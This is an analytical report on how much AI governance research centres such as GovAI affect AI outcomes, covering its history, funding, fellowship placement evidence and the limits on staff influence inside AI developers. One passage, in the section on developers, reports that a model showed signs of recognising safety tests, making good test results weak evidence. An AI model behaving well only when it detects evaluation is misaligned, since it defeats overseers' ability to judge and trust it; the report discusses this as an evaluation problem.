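# How much AI governance research centres such as GovAI affect AI outcomes, and how to find out

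## What GovAI does and how it says it affects AI outcomes

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is an independent non-profit that studies how governments and companies should manage the most capable AI systems, advises both, and trains people who want to work in AI governance. Its main office is in London, and it is opening a second in Washington, DC. AI governance covers decisions such as which AI models a government should regulate, which tests a company should run before releasing a model, and what it should do if the results are alarming.

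GovAI makes none of those decisions itself. It is not a government body and has no power to make rules, inspect anyone or stop a release. Some of the people it trained now work at the UK AI Security Institute, which is a government body. GovAI can affect outcomes only by influencing other people's decisions, usually those of officials or of managers at developers (companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind). This makes its effect hard to observe from outside, and a friendly observer can easily overstate it.

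Several other organisations do comparable work. This report uses "governance research centre" to mean a non-profit or university body that studies how AI should be governed and advises decision-makers. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) dates the centre to 2019 and describes its subject as the security implications of emerging technologies. The Institute for Law and AI works on legal questions. The Horizon Institute for Public Service places people with technical expertise in US congressional offices and federal agencies. The professional networks around these organisations overlap a good deal. For example, Helen Toner, CSET's interim executive director, also sits on GovAI's board.

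### From Yale to London

GovAI (2026) traces its origins to Yale University in 2016 in a job posting, but according to the history on its website, the political scientist Allan Dafoe founded it at Oxford in 2018. Both dates are defensible, because a research group on the global politics of AI started at Yale in 2016, an Oxford programme followed in 2017, and GovAI succeeded both in 2018 as part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

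GovAI left Oxford in 2021 and became a non-profit because Dafoe was taking a senior role at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. Oxford would not let him hold both posts, and GovAI said at the time that its status as an Oxford centre depended on the dual appointment. Dafoe stayed on as president while he ran DeepMind's Long-Term AI Strategy and Governance Team, and Ben Garfinkel, who still leads GovAI, became acting director.

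One reader of the announcement objected that GovAI planned to study how states might regulate AI companies while an employee of one of those companies helped run it. GovAI answered that people with a clear conflict of interest would recuse themselves, and its policy after the relaunch was to take no money from private companies. Dafoe left the board in 2024, but the objection still deserves attention. Having a founder who works at an AI developer gives a centre better access to that developer, but it also gives outsiders more reason to ask whether the centre's advice is independent.

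For its first years outside the University of Oxford, GovAI relied on a fiscal sponsor, Effective Ventures, a charity that lent it legal status and handled much of its administration. GovAI ended that arrangement in 2024. According to its *Annual Report 2024* (2025), it now consists of an American tax-exempt organisation and its British subsidiary. In April 2025 it moved its British office from Oxford to King's Cross in central London to be nearer to policymakers and a larger pool of recruits.

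### Size and funders

GovAI spent $6.07 million in 2024 and $11.9 million in 2025. Full-time staff, including people on one-year visiting posts, rose from about 20 at the start of 2024 to 30 at the end of that year and 40 at the end of 2025. According to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), the 2025 spending was roughly 60% pay and related costs (fellows included), 20% premises and equipment, and 20% contractors, events and travel. Part of the premises spending was a one-off cost of fitting out the London office, so the near-doubling in spending somewhat overstates the growth in activity. The research team grew from 11 people to 17.

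GovAI's named funders for 2025 are Coefficient Giving (a large grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and Longview Philanthropy, along with small donors on two giving platforms. The 2024 list also included the Waking Up Foundation, Frank Batten IV, and several anonymous donors.

Open Philanthropy is GovAI's largest funder among those whose amounts are public. It lists ten grants to GovAI from 2020 to February 2025, totalling about $13.0 million. The three general-support grants dated 2024 total $3.5 million, equal to nearly three-fifths of what GovAI spent that year, though a grant can cover more than one year. GovAI has said that it wants to rely less on a small number of donors.

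The same funder also pays for similar organisations. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* reproduces a grant note recording $11.5 million over two years for another think tank with overlapping interests. Had GovAI never existed, some of its money, and probably some of its people, would have gone to organisations like that one. Any estimate of what GovAI adds has to subtract what that money and those people would have accomplished there.

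### What it produces

GovAI says its mission is to help decision-makers "navigate the transition to a world with advanced AI". It says it does this by producing analysis for institutions that lack information and developing people for institutions that lack staff.

One GovAI team works on safety frameworks, the published policies in which developers state which model capabilities they consider dangerous and what they will do when those capabilities appear. Another models threats. A 2025 report by Luca Righetti is a good example of this work. Developers test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, and Righetti built a simple model to convert the test scores into estimates of risk. He estimates that if AI systems raised the share of science graduates able to synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also helped them plan an attack,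 the yearly probability of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. That is equivalent to 12,000 additional expected deaths a year. The experts who reviewed the report gave forecasts with similar medians and wide uncertainty. A developer could use such an estimate when deciding where to set its danger threshold.

Other papers are much less directly related to decisions about safety. One compares the total cost of building data centres in the United Arab Emirates and the United States, and finds that it is similar in both countries.

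GovAI trains people through three-month fellowships in London and Washington, which hosted several dozen people in 2025, and a one-year Research Scholar post. It also temporarily places its researchers in bodies such as the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the OECD. By late 2026 GovAI had added a part-time course for US policy professionals and a salaried year, with $150,000 in seed money from partner funders, for people who want to found new organisations.

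### Dafoe's theory of impact

In September 2020, Dafoe wrote an essay on why this work should make AI development go better. When GovAI left Oxford the following year, it pointed to the essay as its theory of impact, meaning the steps by which its work is supposed to improve the world.

Dafoe (2020), in *AI Governance*, uses a "two stage asset-decision model" to explain how research helps. Research produces assets, which then improve the consequential decisions that AI researchers, chief executives, generals, diplomats or heads of state will at some point make. The research helps if these people have the assets by the time they decide. The assets he lists are technical solutions, strategic insights, a shared perception of the risks, a more cooperative worldview, competent and well-motivated advisers, and the credibility, authority and connections that get those advisers a hearing.

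Dafoe then contrasts two views of where research gets its value. On the product model, a funder pays for a written answer to a specific question. Research on a COVID-19 vaccine fits this model because everyone knows in advance what a useful result would be. On the field-building model, most of the value comes from what happens to people and institutions during the research. Thoughtful people gain standing, researchers become more competent, junior staff get training, credentials and jobs, and experts from other disciplines get involved. Dafoe puts the share of value from assets other than the written product at "perhaps ~80%" for AI governance. He thinks the written product counts for more in technical AI safety research, but still for less than half.

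He finds it ironic that the best way to build a field may still be to insist on good papers, much as governments award science grants on the merits of the research but justify the budget by the trained people and spin-off companies that result. On this view, the data-centre paper can be worthwhile even if it changes nobody's mind about data centres, provided that its author learned how to do policy analysis and goes on to a job where that skill matters.

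Dafoe's main argument for the field-building model is that nobody can write the needed plan in advance. For example, he predicts that any blueprint for international control of AI drafted many years ahead "is almost guaranteed to fail", because the right plan depends on which governments are strong, what the technology can do and who is in office at the time. Even if the plan fails, working on it produces people who know the problem well.

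Dafoe's example is nuclear weapons. H.G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early that the world would need some form of global control. But the attempt at control in 1945 and 1946 depended on details Wells could not have foreseen: Soviet and American misunderstandings, espionage, the institutional rules of the new United Nations, and the personalities involved. The most serious proposal, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of people like Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the bomb project, almost stopped the proposal. Dafoe says Bernard Baruch, who presented the American plan to the United Nations, distorted it and argued for it badly. Dafoe concludes that the world needs experts with broad knowledge who are ready to adapt it and are trusted by whoever holds power.

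The nuclear example supports Dafoe on the need for experts, but it is much less encouraging about what they achieve. In 1946 the experts had access to government and wrote a good plan, yet no system of international control followed. Dafoe's two stages end at the decision. In the nuclear case, the government first took a position that departed from the experts' advice, and then failed to reach an agreement with the Soviet Union.

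The 80% figure is Dafoe's personal judgement about the field he was then leading, and he gives no data or method for it. It also makes the theory hard to refute, since a paper that nobody used can always count as training for its author. The figure dates from 2020, and Dafoe concedes in a footnote that the product model fits better as problems become clear and urgent and need a written solution. Since then the EU has passed an AI Act, and GovAI researchers have helped to draft the code of practice under it. The text itself matters a great deal in such work, so the share that Dafoe gave to everything else has probably fallen.

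GovAI's idea of a good outcome has also changed. Dafoe wrote mainly for readers worried about human extinction and other permanent disasters. In 2026, GovAI also writes about economic dislocation, threats to national security, and how valuable AI systems can spread quickly. Two evaluators could therefore agree on every fact about GovAI and still disagree about how much good it does, if one cares only about catastrophe and the other cares about all of these issues.

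### The chain from training to outcomes

Dafoe's two stages are too coarse for testing the claim, because each of them contains several steps that can fail separately. Spelled out, the chain has five stages:

1. **Training and advice.** GovAI trains a researcher or produces an analysis.
2. **Posts and access.** The researcher takes a job close to a decision, or a decision-maker reads the analysis or asks its author for help.
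3. **Changed decisions.** The institution decides something different from what it would otherwise have decided.
4. **Implementation.** The institution, or the companies it regulates, carry the decision out.
5. **Outcomes.** AI development goes better as a result.

Many things have to go right for a former fellow's work to prevent harm. Suppose she joins a developer, helps to write its safety framework and argues for a stricter threshold on biological capabilities, which the company adopts. Two years later a model reaches the threshold, the company holds it back until safeguards are ready, and someone who would have used it to make a pathogen cannot do so. But her manager might never ask for her view, or might ask and then overrule her. The company might adopt the threshold and then waive it when a rival releases a stronger model. Even if the company keeps its word, the attacker might use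 the rival's model.

GovAI publishes the most information about the items at the top of this list. It counts papers, applicants, fellows and staff, and it names employers that alumni have joined and institutions that have sought its researchers' advice. It gives no figure for decisions changed, and nobody could expect it to count disasters averted.

### Counterfactual impact, replaceability and expected impact

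Suppose Anna takes a job as the lifeguard at a town pool and rescues three swimmers. Without her, another applicant, Ben, would have taken the job and rescued two of the three. Anna's **counterfactual impact**, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without her, is one rescue.

**Replaceability** is the degree to which someone else would have done the same work or filled the same post. Anna is highly replaceable, since Ben would have done two-thirds of what she did. Had the pool found no other applicant, her counterfactual impact would have been all three rescues. GovAI's case for its training therefore depends heavily on its claim that institutions are short of expert staff, because a trained person adds far more in a post that would otherwise stay empty than in one with fifty good candidates waiting. If Ben, once turned down, goes to guard a lake that had no lifeguard,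 the people he saves there also count towards Anna's impact, because he would have been at the pool had she not applied.

Before the summer begins, nobody knows how many swimmers will get into trouble. Say there is a 70% chance that Anna saves nobody whom Ben would have missed, a 20% chance that she saves one such person, and a 10% chance that she saves two. Her **expected impact** is the value of each possible outcome times its probability, added up, in comparison with her absence:

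0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4 rescues.

Anna, a lifeguard, will most likely save no one in a given year, but hiring her can still be worthwhile. A year without a rescue is therefore only weak evidence that she was useless, and the same goes for a governance research centre that has a year without visible results. Both could also do harm. Anna might distract a parent who was already watching their child, and a centre might persuade a government to adopt a harmful rule.

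### Why the weakest link sets the limit

In the invented case of the safety framework, every step has to succeed for the outcome to improve. The probability that the whole chain holds is then the product of the probabilities of its steps, where each is the chance that a step succeeds given that the earlier ones did. With made-up numbers, let there be an 80% chance that a trained person reaches a relevant post, a 50% chance that she then changes a decision, a 50% chance that the company carries the decision out, and a 5% chance that carrying it out improves the outcome:

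0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.01, or 1%.

Because no factor is greater than one, the product cannot exceed the smallest factor. If GovAI made the first three steps certain, the total would still be only 5%. Raising placement alone from 80% to 100% would lift the total from 1% to 1.25%, while raising the last step from 5% to 10% would double it. Even good evidence about the first step is therefore of little use in estimating the total.

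Work with a low probability of success can still be worthwhile if the stakes are high enough. A 1% chance of preventing an epidemic, for example, is worth a great deal. GovAI also trains many people, which gives it many attempts, but those attempts are not independent. If developers abandon their safety frameworks whenever a competitor pulls ahead, they will do so no matter who drafted the text, and a hundred well-placed alumni will all fail for the same reason.

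## Whether the fellowships change who works in AI governance

According to GovAI's figures, many of its fellows go on to work in AI governance, but the figures don't measure how many would have done so without the fellowship, or how many took a post that someone equally good would otherwise have filled.

### From application to first post

Applications for GovAI's three-month fellowships rose from 670 in 2023 to 9,700 in 2024, and GovAI reports 18,000 for 2025. It hosted 36 fellows in 2024 and 81 in 2025, and planned about 100 places for 2026. The director's note at the front of the 2025 report gives 74 fellows for 2025 and does not explain the difference. The calculations below use 81 because it fits the report's growth rate of 125% over 2024.

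GovAI received about 220 applications for each fellowship place in 2025, compared with about 28 in 2023. These ratios are rough, because fellows who start in January apply the year before and one person can apply more than once. GovAI takes the growth as a sign of rising interest in the field, but some of it may have happened because chatbots make written applications quick to produce. GovAI gives no breakdown of the applications by quality.

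The selection process has become longer as the numbers have grown. Applicants to GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2025* sent a written submission, then did a remote work test and an interview. The *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* added an automated assessment of about 20 minutes before the work test. The *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* describes this assessment as a test of abstract reasoning and adds reference checks to the interview. Applications for that cohort closed in July 2026, the paid work test was in August, the interviews were in September, and the fellows start in January.

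GovAI says it looks for clear and even-handed writing, relevant expertise, good judgement about which research is worth doing, and "a serious interest in using your career to contribute to AI governance". It doesn't require a degree but expects the best candidates to have done graduate study, research or related work. Successful applicants probably had good prospects already, and certainly wanted to work in the field.

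Fellows in London receive £12,000 for the three months. They spend the first two weeks getting to know the field and then settle on a research project with a supervisor from GovAI's staff or network. The project might produce a journal article, a report, an op-ed or a blog post. GovAI also runs weekly seminars, question sessions with experts, skills workshops and social events, and encourages fellows to talk to its staff and contacts about what job to look for next.

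In 2026 GovAI added an "Applied Track" for people who want to work in operations, communications, programme management and similar roles. These fellows work on projects proposed by GovAI or a partner organisation. Partners have included the UK AI Security Institute and Coefficient Giving. For the fellow, this can be close to a trial period with a possible employer.

For their first jobs after the fellowship, fellows from 2024 went to the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, the EU AI Office, the US Department of Commerce, the RAND think tank and Google DeepMind, among others. Fellows from 2025 went to the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Institute for Law and AI. GovAI also hosted 14 Research Scholars in 2024 and 15 in 2025, some of whom moved on to the EU AI Office, the AI Security Institute and Microsoft. GovAI chose these examples and does not report how many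 people went to each employer.

### What GovAI has measured

GovAI ran its first comprehensive survey of alumni in 2024. The great majority of those who answered said that the fellowship had sped up their careers and significantly increased their future impact. On average they estimated that it had put them one year ahead and raised their impact by 50%.

GovAI has not published the questions, the number of people who answered, or the share of alumni they represent. The missing response rate is a serious gap because alumni who left the field have less reason to fill in a form from the organisation that tried to bring them into it. An average can also hide large differences between people. If nine people report no acceleration and a tenth person reports ten years, the average is one year.

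A more fundamental problem is that the survey asked people to judge how their lives would have gone without the fellowship. A former fellow at the AI Security Institute can say how she heard about the job, but not which job she would have found if GovAI had turned her down. She also has reasons to overstate the fellowship's effect, because she probably liked the people and the fellowship is on her CV. The 50% figure is even harder to interpret, because it is a percentage of a quantity that nobody has measured.

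The one-year estimate is easier to use, but it implies a modest effect. Someone who enters AI governance in 2025 instead of 2026 adds one year of work to the field, much less than the whole career added by someone who would otherwise never have entered. If most alumni are right about the one year, GovAI's fellowships mainly bring forward careers that would have happened anyway. That can still be valuable if the important decisions about AI are made in the next few years.

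According to the 2025 report, about 60% of alumni had a longer-term role in AI governance a year after their fellowship ended. Most of the rest were in graduate education, temporary posts or other fields, including other kinds of AI safety work. This is better evidence than the survey because it is about where people work, which an outsider could in principle check. GovAI has also built its first full database of alumni careers, though it does not say whether the 60% figure comes from there.

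The 60% figure has three weaknesses. GovAI does not define a longer-term role in AI governance, so it is unclear whether a policy job at a technology company counts. Some fellows may have worked in the field before the fellowship, in which case it did not bring them in. The figure also describes earlier cohorts. When GovAI wrote the report at the start of 2026, none of the 81 fellows of 2025 had been out of the programme for a full year. They may do worse than the earlier fellows, who came from cohorts of a few dozen a year at most and looked for work when fewer other people were finishing such programmes.

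### Clay's dataset of 647 profiles

The best outside count is Christopher Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, based on the LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni of nine AI safety and governance fellowships, including 118 from GovAI. Clay roughly estimates that 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety, most of them at non-profits.

That is higher than GovAI's own 60%, but Clay's figure covers all nine fellowships together, several of them technical, and counts any work in AI safety. He also included people who were still on a fellowship. He told a reader that he had no formal definition of working in AI safety and "was eyeballing it a bit". He used AI tools to extract the data, then judged each case himself, and he asks readers to treat the result as a rough indication. His sample leaves out anyone who did not mention the fellowship on LinkedIn. Someone who has gone back to corporate law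 is probably less likely to mention it than someone who works at a safety institute, so the true share is probably lower.

Clay's counts of repeat fellowships are more reliable, because they need less judgement. Of the 118 GovAI alumni, 24 had done at least one other fellowship. Fifteen did one before GovAI and 12 did one afterwards, so a few did both. Thirteen people moved between GovAI and ERA, a research fellowship in Cambridge, and nine between GovAI and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

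ERA's *Alumni outcomes* describes a 2023 fellow who later became a Research Scholar at GovAI and now works on AI governance at Microsoft. ERA and GovAI can each count her as a success, so a funder who adds their claims together would count her twice.

Some fellows do not go straight from GovAI to the permanent job that the fellowship was supposed to lead to. About one in ten of the GovAI alumni in the dataset went on to another short programme instead. One commenter on Clay's post thought this was fine, since some people need six months to change careers and others need three.

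### Would they have got there anyway?

If GovAI had selected the same 81 people and then cancelled the fellowship, some of them would still have been working in AI governance a year later. They were good writers with relevant experience, and they wanted such a job enough to take a reasoning test, a work test and an interview. The fellowship's effect is the 60% of fellows who work in AI governance minus the share who would have done so anyway, and nobody knows how large that share is.

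Programmes of this kind have hardly tried to find out whether they change who works in the field. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist with no stake in any of the programmes, audited 17 of them in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). None had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. Her audit did not include GovAI, but GovAI's annual reports also lack such a comparison and don't give survey response rates.

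MATS, a fellowship in technical AI safety research, is one of the more open programmes, and its figures show how much a response rate matters. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* (utilistrutil, 2024) reports that 72 alumni from the first four cohorts, 46% of the total, answered a survey. Of these, 78%, or about 56 people, were doing AI alignment research in a job, in an internship or on their own. The share among all of the roughly 157 alumni surely lies between 36%, which assumes that nobody who ignored the survey was still in the field, and 90%, which assumes that all of them were. That range is very wide, and GovAI's survey does not allow even this calculation.

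A larger MATS survey in 2025 drew 123 responses, but it does not solve the problem because, according to *Where do MATS alumni go?*, engaged and successful alumni were more likely to respond.

Thomas-Walters also notes that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without any stipend. People willing to do a demanding research programme unpaid tend to find another way into the field. She suspects that MATS may be measuring how well it selects people and reporting this as the effect of the programme. The same suspicion applies to GovAI, which now admits a far smaller share of applicants than in 2023.

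Ryan Kidd of MATS has replied that the best candidates would presumably have gone somewhere better if they could, since a permanent job at a safety organisation pays more and is more prestigious than a fellowship. The same argument applies to GovAI. Few people would take £12,000 for three months in London if the AI Security Institute had already offered them a permanent post. But this only shows that fellows had no such offer when they started. GovAI counts them a year after the programme ends, and by then they might have found one without the fellowship.

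The selection problem is probably smaller for some fellows than for others. GovAI says that more of its applicants are now mid- or late-career professionals who want to move from a neighbouring field. A cybersecurity manager who knows nobody in AI policy may have little chance of entering the field without help, however able she is. A recent Oxford graduate who has already done one AI safety fellowship has a much better chance. If GovAI wants to change who works in the field, it should often choose the manager over the graduate, even when the graduate has the higher score.

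### What contacts and credentials can do

Defenders of the fellowships have a good answer to the selection problem. AI governance is a small field, and much of its hiring depends on personal connections and on whether a well-known person or institution backs a candidate's work. An able person outside the network may not hear about a post or get a reply to an email. Three months at GovAI give her a published paper, a supervisor who can write a reference, and a few dozen acquaintances who will soon work at the institutions that hire.

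There is some evidence for this. Alumni in GovAI's 2024 survey said that the wider professional network had contributed a great deal to their later careers. One ERA fellow wrote that the programme had given her "the time and legitimacy to speak to experts", and another thought it highly likely that he would not have his present job without the contacts he made there. ERA chose these testimonials for its website, so they show that the thing happens and tell us nothing about how often. <br>

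The strongest individual cases are alumni who founded new organisations. Marius Hobbhahn, a MATS alumnus, said that Apollo Research, which he founded to test AI models for dangerous behaviour, would not exist without MATS. GovAI alumni have started the Safe AI Forum, which convenes international dialogues on AI safety, and Trajectory Labs, which builds safety evaluations for developers. Founders do not take jobs from other candidates, although they may compete with other founders for grants.

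I find the argument from contacts persuasive as far as it goes.

If a fellow gets a job because having GovAI on her CV helped her application, she takes the place of another applicant, and the number of jobs stays the same. The field gains only if she does the job better than the runner-up would have, or if the employer spends less time sifting candidates.

### Fellowships in other fields

The Horizon Institute for Public Service's Horizon Fellowship has one of the highest placement rates among AI programmes. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal* (2026) repeats the programme's claim that over 90% of its alumni moved into full-time policy or government roles. Horizon fellows already work full-time in a congressional office, a federal agency or a think tank during the fellowship, so many only have to stay in the same line of work,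 while GovAI's fellows still have to find such a job. Horizon was also one of the 17 programmes in which Thomas-Walters found no comparison group.

Better evidence comes from outside AI. In *Getting Your Foot in the Door*, Linos, Sciepura and Wall (2025) studied four American fellowships that bring people into federal, state or local government, including the Presidential Management Fellows Program. They measured how much government employment rose among fellows after the programme, and subtracted the rise over the same period among finalists, who reached the last stage of the application but did not get an offer or a placement. The data cover 2,141 people in 17 cohorts and come from public professional profiles, so the results do not depend on who answers a survey.

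In the year after the fellowship, fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to hold a government job. The gap shrank over time but remained statistically significant for at least eight years. The programmes changed where people worked, but fellows were no more likely than finalists to be employed. Finalists more often went into universities, consulting, law and private companies.

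The fellowships seem to do more than select people who would have entered government anyway. The finalists who were turned away had passed nearly the same selection as the fellows and wanted the same careers, yet far fewer of them were in government a year later. But 57% of these finalists did work in government at some point in the following years, without the fellowship.

The study makes it plausible that GovAI's fellowships have a real effect, but does not show how large it is. It could well be smaller than 30 points. The American programmes put fellows into government jobs for one or two years, and in some cases the agency can hire them directly at the end. GovAI offers three months at a research centre and no post afterwards. The study's finalists may also have been slightly weaker candidates than the fellows in ways the method does not correct for. On the other hand, AI governance has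 fewer established routes in than American government does, so each one might matter more.

### When a fellow takes someone else's job

Thomas-Walters argues that a placement makes the field grow only if the person would not otherwise have got such a job and the employer would not otherwise have found someone equally good. The finalist study provides evidence on the first condition but doesn't settle the second, because a fellow who enters government may have taken a job that an equally good applicant would otherwise have got.

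How often the fellowships change who works in AI governance depends on what the field is short of. GovAI says that expertise and staff are scarce, especially in government. A commenter on *A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines* says an employer may get 300 to 500 applicants for a post and turn away many who are about as capable as the person it hires. That is one person's account, but the 18,000 applications GovAI has received also suggest that many people are willing to do this work.

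Both can be right, because the shortage may be limited to certain roles. Thomas-Walters cites a review by Weronika Żurek, who finds that the AI safety field is short of senior mentors, experienced operators and grant-makers, and expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish research fellowships in 2026 alone. GovAI partly agrees. It lists operations and communications staff, research and programme managers, and policy engagement professionals among the roles most in demand. Fellows on the Applied Track are therefore less likely than junior researchers to displace an equally good candidate, but most of GovAI's fellows so far have been researchers.

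A candidate who loses a job to a former fellow may take another job in AI governance, in which case the field still gains a person. But if funders and governments pay for a fixed number of posts, someone else will miss out, and the fellowships can only raise the quality of the people hired.

### How many additional people

With two assumptions, these considerations give a number for the 2025 cohort. If GovAI's 60% holds for it, about 49 of the 81 fellows will be in a longer-term governance role after a year. Assume that 40% of the 81, about 32 people, would have been in such a role anyway. Assume also that half of the remainder displaced someone equally good who then left the field. The calculation is:

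- in post: 81 × 0.60 ≈ 49
- in post because of the fellowship: 81 × (0.60 − 0.40) ≈ 16
- additional to the field: 16 × 0.5 ≈ 8

Nobody has measured the 40% or the half. The table shows how far the answer moves when they change.

| Share who would have been in post anyway | In post because of the fellowship | Additional if a quarter displaced others | Additional if half did | Additional if three-quarters did |
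|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24 | 18 | 12 | 6 |
| 40% | 16 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 50% | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |

The top row shows the result for an effect of 30 percentage points, the same as in the American government fellowships. Even with that effect, the number of additional people is well below the 49 implied by a placement rate. If 60% of these fellows would have found such work anyway, the number would be zero in every row.

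Eight extra people a year could still matter, because AI governance is a small field and a few dozen more specialists over five years would be noticeable in institutions that employ only a handful. The length of time they stay matters as much as their number. Eight people who would not otherwise have joined the field add 40 years of work if each stays for five years. If they would have joined a year later anyway, the fellowships add only eight years of work.

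Counting fellows also treats them all as equal, and the people who run such programmes often doubt that they are. A commenter who works with ML4Good, which runs AI safety training courses, told Thomas-Walters that the organisation runs each course mainly for its three best participants, whom it often expects to achieve more than the other 12 combined. If GovAI's cohorts are similar, the fellowship's effect depends almost entirely on whether it changed the careers of the best few. Thomas-Walters answered that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to have succeeded without help. She may well be right about people who already knew the field and had contacts in it, but her answer is weaker for brilliant outsiders who had never thought of working on AI. GovAI has not said how many of its best alumni were outsiders.

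## What governance staff can change inside AI developers

Some fellows take AI governance jobs at developers. Others join organisations close to the developers, such as the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's safety association, which GovAI names among the employers of its 2024 fellows. These people work near important decisions but rarely make them. A governance researcher at a developer reports to a manager, and the executives above that manager have to raise money, release products and keep up with rivals.

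### How an employee can affect the company

The most visible way governance staff can influence a developer is by drafting its internal policy. Whoever writes the safety framework chooses definitions and thresholds that busy executives may well leave unchanged. But management approves the text and can change it later, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its policy in 2026. Under OpenAI's April 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, company leaders decide, and the board can overrule them.

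The same revision removed persuasion from the dangers the framework tracks. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue. A safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought the change was reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and misuse can be handled through the terms of service. The people who put persuasion into the first version in December 2023 still changed OpenAI's policy for about 16 months. The researcher spoke anonymously because his employer does not let him talk to the press without permission. Most governance staff work under similar rules, so they can seldom appeal to the public when they lose an argument.

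An employee who runs evaluations influences what the company knows about its models. She can choose a hard test and report a bad result plainly, which makes it awkward for anyone to claim ignorance later. Management still decides how many weeks she gets before the launch and how bad a result must be to delay it. Models are also becoming harder to test. OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had. If a model behaves well because it has noticed the test, a good result is weak evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

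Staff who advise on a release turn such results into a recommendation, but the chief executive or a senior deputy usually makes the final decision. The adviser has to weigh an uncertain harm against the obvious drawbacks of a delay, because the launch has a date and a rival may have one too. Colleagues will probably stop consulting an adviser who objects to every launch.

Governance staff can also carry information to the leadership. This is difficult because bad news passes through managers who have reasons to soften it. Helen Toner, then a director of OpenAI, later said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. GovAI's researchers have studied one remedy, an internal audit function that would give a developer's board a better view of the risks the company is taking. Even with better information, the board or chief executive still makes the decision and may disagree with the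 auditor.

The last option is to threaten to resign. The employee needs nobody's approval, but a single resignation hurts a large company only if she is hard to replace or her departure attracts publicity. If she resigns, she loses her salary, possibly some of her shares, and all of her internal access. If the company refuses her demand and she stays, nobody will believe her next threat.

### Allan Dafoe at Google DeepMind

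While Dafoe ran GovAI, he informally advised DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and its co-founder Shane Legg. In an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said he joined the company because an employee better understands which decisions it faces and can advise many more of the people who make them. He thinks a great deal in history depends on who is present at a critical moment and what ideas they bring.

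Dafoe now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. He described his team as "quite small", with three areas of work. It tests models for dangerous capabilities and tries to forecast when new ones will arrive, advises on rules and institutions, and looks further ahead for problems that more powerful AI could bring. He says the testing and forecasting work led to the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy for extreme risks from its most capable models.

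The public record partly supports him. In 2023 Dafoe and several DeepMind colleagues published *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* with researchers from GovAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and elsewhere. They argued that developers should test for dangerous capabilities and let the results guide decisions about training and release. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, follows the same logic. Dafoe was one of three people who signed the announcement, so his team probably shaped the framework.

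It is much less likely that Google has a framework only because of Dafoe. Anthropic had published one in September 2023 and OpenAI in December. The British government had asked the leading companies for their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, and a few days after Google's announcement the companies promised at a summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks. Google was going to need one in any case. Dafoe probably got the framework published earlier, improved it, or both. To find out how much he improved it, an evaluator would have to compare the drafts with the published text and ask who argued for which threshold, which nobody outside Google can do.

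Drafting the framework also did not give Dafoe's team the power to apply it. Under the February 2025 version, Google's internal councils approve the company's response to a dangerous capability. Owen Larter, DeepMind's head of frontier policy, says in Hindustan Times' *AI governance is never a solved problem* that the company revises the framework over time. A good threshold in the first version therefore helps only if someone defends it in later revisions.

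Dafoe also said he joined DeepMind to strengthen leaders who have the right character for such decisions, and he praised Hassabis and Legg for their wisdom and concern with safety. That part of the plan depended on Hassabis staying in charge, but Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that he gave up the post in August 2026. According to Google's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Hassabis will advise the people who run DeepMind and work with Google's chief executive on strategy for AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches humans at every kind of task). So Dafoe, who joined to advise Hassabis, now advises someone who no longer runs DeepMind. He may have lost little influence, because he has had years to build relationships with the other leaders. But a plan that relies on one executive's character can fail suddenly for reasons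 unrelated to safety.

Google can also move its safety staff. In 2024 it moved some of its responsible-AI teams into DeepMind so that they would be, as Google's *Building for our AI future* put it, "closer to where the models are built and scaled". DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that a responsibility team of about 90 people was to leave DeepMind for the part of Google that handles lobbying and public policy, and that some inside the company feared for the team's independence and its ability to spot risks in new models. The two moves may not involve the same people. Dafoe had said his team works with the responsibility teams, so the change could affect him even if his team stays where it is.

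### Alex Turner and the Pentagon contract

Dafoe worked on a document that Google had reasons to want, whereas Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to stop an AI deal with the Pentagon that Google wanted. Turner recounts his campaign in *Why I Left Google DeepMind*. He had better access than most employees. He put his case to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, over lunch, and wrote directly to the chief executive when others did not respond. Senior managers insisted that Google would not give in to the Pentagon's demands. Turner drew up his own framework, but nobody evaluated it. Google signed the deal, and Turner left the company.

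In *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, thezvi writes that Google's deal with the Pentagon lets the government use Google's models for essentially anything it wants, including autonomous weapons. He also says Hassabis sold DeepMind to Google on the condition that nothing like this would happen. If so, Google did not keep even a promise it made to a founder when it bought his company.

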